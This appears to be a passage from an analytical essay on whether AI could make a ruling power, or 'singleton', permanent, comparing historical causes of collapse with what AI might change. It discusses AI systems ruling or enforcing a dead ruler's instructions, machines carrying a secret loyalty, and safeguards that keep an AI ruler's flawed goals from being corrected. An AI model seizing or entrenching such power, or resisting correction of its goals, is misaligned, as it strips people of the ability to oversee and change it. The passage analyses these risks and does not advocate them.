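In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events this century other than extinction could also have effects that last almost indefinitely. One mechanism he discusses is the use of AI to enforce institutions. Another is longer life, since rulers who did not age could keep power without an heir. People might also design their successors to share their values, and a civilisation that had already discovered most useful technologies would face fewer upheavals from new ones.

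MacAskill's argument does not require a singleton. If settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack, for instance, the groups that first claimed them could keep them even if no one controlled all of them. A permanent balance between several powers could exclude everyone else as firmly as a single ruler could.

### Which causes of collapse would remain?

The table compares some historical causes of collapse with what AI might change.

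| Historical cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler's death | Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire | Nearly everything, if an AI rules or carries out a dead ruler's instructions |
| Disloyal soldiers | Rome had more than 20 emperors between 235 and 284, and most died violently | A great deal, but anyone who could alter the AI would become a new danger |
| Foreign coalitions | European states formed seven coalitions against revolutionary France and Napoleon | Little until the ruler has disarmed every rival |
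| The cost of rule | Britain could not afford to hold India after the Second World War | Much of the cost of officials and soldiers, less of the damage from resistance |
| Bad decisions | Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 | Some errors, but copies of one AI could all make the same mistake |

AI would help most with succession and disloyalty, which have ended many governments. But replacing soldiers with machines would end the danger of mutiny only if nobody had given the machines a secret loyalty. Checks by independent systems could help, though using several kinds of AI might make a split between them more likely.

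Before a singleton is complete, the main danger to the leader is a coalition of its rivals. Once the leader starts to use its power, the others can see what to expect. The Office of Net Assessment study describes how the 1948 Communist coup in Czechoslovakia alarmed Western governments, which had been more willing to tolerate Soviet influence over neighbouring countries than outright Communist rule there. Britain's naval dominance provoked less resistance, perhaps because other countries also benefited from safe seas. A leader that shared the benefits of its AI might similarly delay a coalition, but sharing could also help its rivals catch up. Once the leader had disarmed all its rivals, no outside coalition could form.

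The effort needed to rule depends on how much the ruler wants to control. After 1945 the Soviet Union let Finland govern itself at home as long as it did nothing that threatened Soviet security, and the possibility of an invasion was enough to make Finland comply. This took much less effort than imposing Communist governments on Eastern Europe. A singleton that only wanted to prevent rivals could rule similarly, by inspecting chip factories and laboratories and leaving most other matters to local governments. But according to one study, Stalin may have held back in Finland partly for fear of pushing Sweden into NATO, and under a singleton small countries would have no rival alliance to join.

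Storing the founders' minds would not fully solve the problem of stable goals. A mind restarted after a million years would know nothing about the world it had to judge, so someone would have to explain that world to it. Its answer might depend on the explanation, which would give power to whoever provided it. Error correction also works only when errors are independent. If a faulty update reached all 15 copies at once, comparing them would not reveal the fault.

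If developers misunderstood what goals they had trained their AI to pursue, a very stable institution would preserve that mistake. People in a human government can notice that a policy has failed and change it, but the safeguards that protect a singleton from unwanted change might also prevent it from learning from failure. Its rulers could allow some amendments, but someone could use any amendment procedure to change the goals deliberately.

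An AI ruler that built a more intelligent successor would need to be sure that the successor shared its goals. If it had no rivals, it could test the successor for centuries or decide never to build it, but if a rival were only a few months behind, it would have to risk building the successor or be overtaken. A lead large enough to remove all competition would therefore make it easier for the ruler to keep its goals stable.

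The four requirements also apply differently to different rulers. A single AI would have the easiest succession because it could restore itself from a saved copy, but a flaw in its goals would affect everything it did. A population of AI systems could survive the loss of many members but would need rules for settling disputes. In a state that commanded AI, the human leaders would remain the least stable part. A democracy chooses new leaders every few years so that its goals can change, and even a careful government could hand its advantage to a successor who wanted to use it very differently. A dictator could avoid elections, but if he wanted his goals to outlast him, he would have to trust an AI to carry them out.
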